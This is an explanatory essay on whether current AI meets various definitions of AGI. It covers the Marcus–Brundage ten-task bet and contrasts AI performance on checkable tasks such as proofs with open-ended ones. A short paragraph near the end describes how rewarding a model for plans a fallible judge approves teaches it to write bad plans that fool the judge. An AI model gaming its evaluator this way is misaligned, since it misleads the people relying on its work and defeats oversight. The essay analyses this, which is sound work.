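In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, tried to replace such exchanges with something checkable. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, none of them physical, and the two agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Brundage bet that AI would manage eight by the end of 2027. He will give $20,000 to charity if he is wrong, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage is right.

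| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists |
| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases |
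| | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books |
| | Write Oscar-quality screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries |
| | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide. They can count a task that nobody has bothered to attempt if they think AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The ten tasks shouldn't require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is fine.

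On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Two now look close. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of conversion the last task requires, but a later clarification suggests requiring success on all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task, though its games are much simpler than most that people buy. The Riemann proof might count as a Nobel-quality discovery if the judges treat mathematics as a science and find that people did little of the work.

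Only six of the tasks are below the level of the most capable people, so a system must do at least two tasks at that level to reach eight. Very few people could do two of those, and perhaps nobody could do eight tasks in total. Success would therefore be strong evidence of generality, but failure would be weak evidence that a system is less capable than an ordinary person.

### The definitions applied

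The table applies the main definitions to the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. "Met" means a single system does what the definition requires.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broad competence | Met | Models have been able to attempt almost any written task since 2023, and the best now reach expert level in several fields |
| Median skilled adult on most tasks | Not measured | No test with skilled human baselines covers most cognitive tasks |
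| Every ability at the human median | Not measured | DeepMind's ten-faculty framework came without results for real systems, and lasting memory is a likely failure |
| Learning new games as efficiently as people | Met | Models from three companies are near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people | Not measured | ARC-AGI-3 covers only small games with fixed rules |
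| Outperforming people at most paid work | Not met | Much paid work is physical, and none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff |
| Structure: a model of the world | Met in simple games | Astra wrote down and used accurate models of unfamiliar games |
| Structure: learning that lasts after training | Not met | Models can save notes, but their own knowledge stays as it was |

The verdict on paid work is the most open to challenge. Epoch AI is one employer, and its research tasks are not typical of the economy. If the definition covered only work at a computer, a verdict of "not measured" would be fairer. But under OpenAI's charter, a model without a body would have to outperform people at nearly all desk work to make up for the plumbing, nursing and building it can't do, and the little evidence available doesn't suggest that current models do.

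We can guess how current systems compare with the median skilled adult. The best models almost certainly match that adult in mathematics and most programming, and probably in translation and answering factual questions. It is more doubtful that they do so on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated context. Whether they match the median skilled adult on "most tasks" depends on how one divides and counts the tasks.

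Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim that AI had become AGI by outperforming well-educated adults. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychology, levels of capability and learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The biggest change since then is in learning efficiency, for which he cited a best competition score of 24% on an earlier set of ARC puzzles.

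Chen and colleagues can fairly say that current systems meet their definition, and by a wider margin than when they wrote. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to their question. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. The table supports this, though nobody has measured whether systems reach human level in several of those senses.

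### Why a system can beat everyone at proofs and still be a poor colleague

In the same month as the Riemann proof, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to check the result, as a computer can check a formal proof. Planning a company's move into a new market is open-ended.

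Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to identify the successful ones, and a proof checker can always identify a correct proof. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 tries, it has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 tries. The system then looks like a brilliant mathematician, although 99.9% of its attempts are wrong.

Suppose the same model also produces one excellent market plan in 1,000, and this time a human judge has to pick it out. The judge recognises every excellent plan but wrongly approves 1% of the others. Out of 5,000 plans, the judge will approve about five excellent ones and 50 bad ones, so an approved plan has only a 9% chance of being excellent. Generating more plans doesn't help, because the number of bad plans approved grows in proportion to the number of excellent ones. An ordinary manager who writes a decent plan most of the time would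 be more useful to the company.

Training has the same weakness. Developers can reward a model each time the proof checker accepts its work, and it will get better at proofs. But if they reward it for plans that the judge approves, ten out of every eleven rewards go to bad plans, and the model learns to write bad plans that the judge will approve.

Open-ended work also depends more on things nobody writes down. A commenter on Leiter Reports said that law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The explanation offered was that the models learn from published decisions, while judges also act on reasons that never appear in them. A new court clerk learns some of those reasons within months by watching the judge, but a model could read every published judgment and still miss them. In mathematics, by contrast, everything that makes a proof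 correct is on the page.

Better judges would narrow the gap, and the best test of a market plan is for a company to try it. But the company might wait two years for a result that also depends on luck, whereas a proof checker can return a result within seconds.
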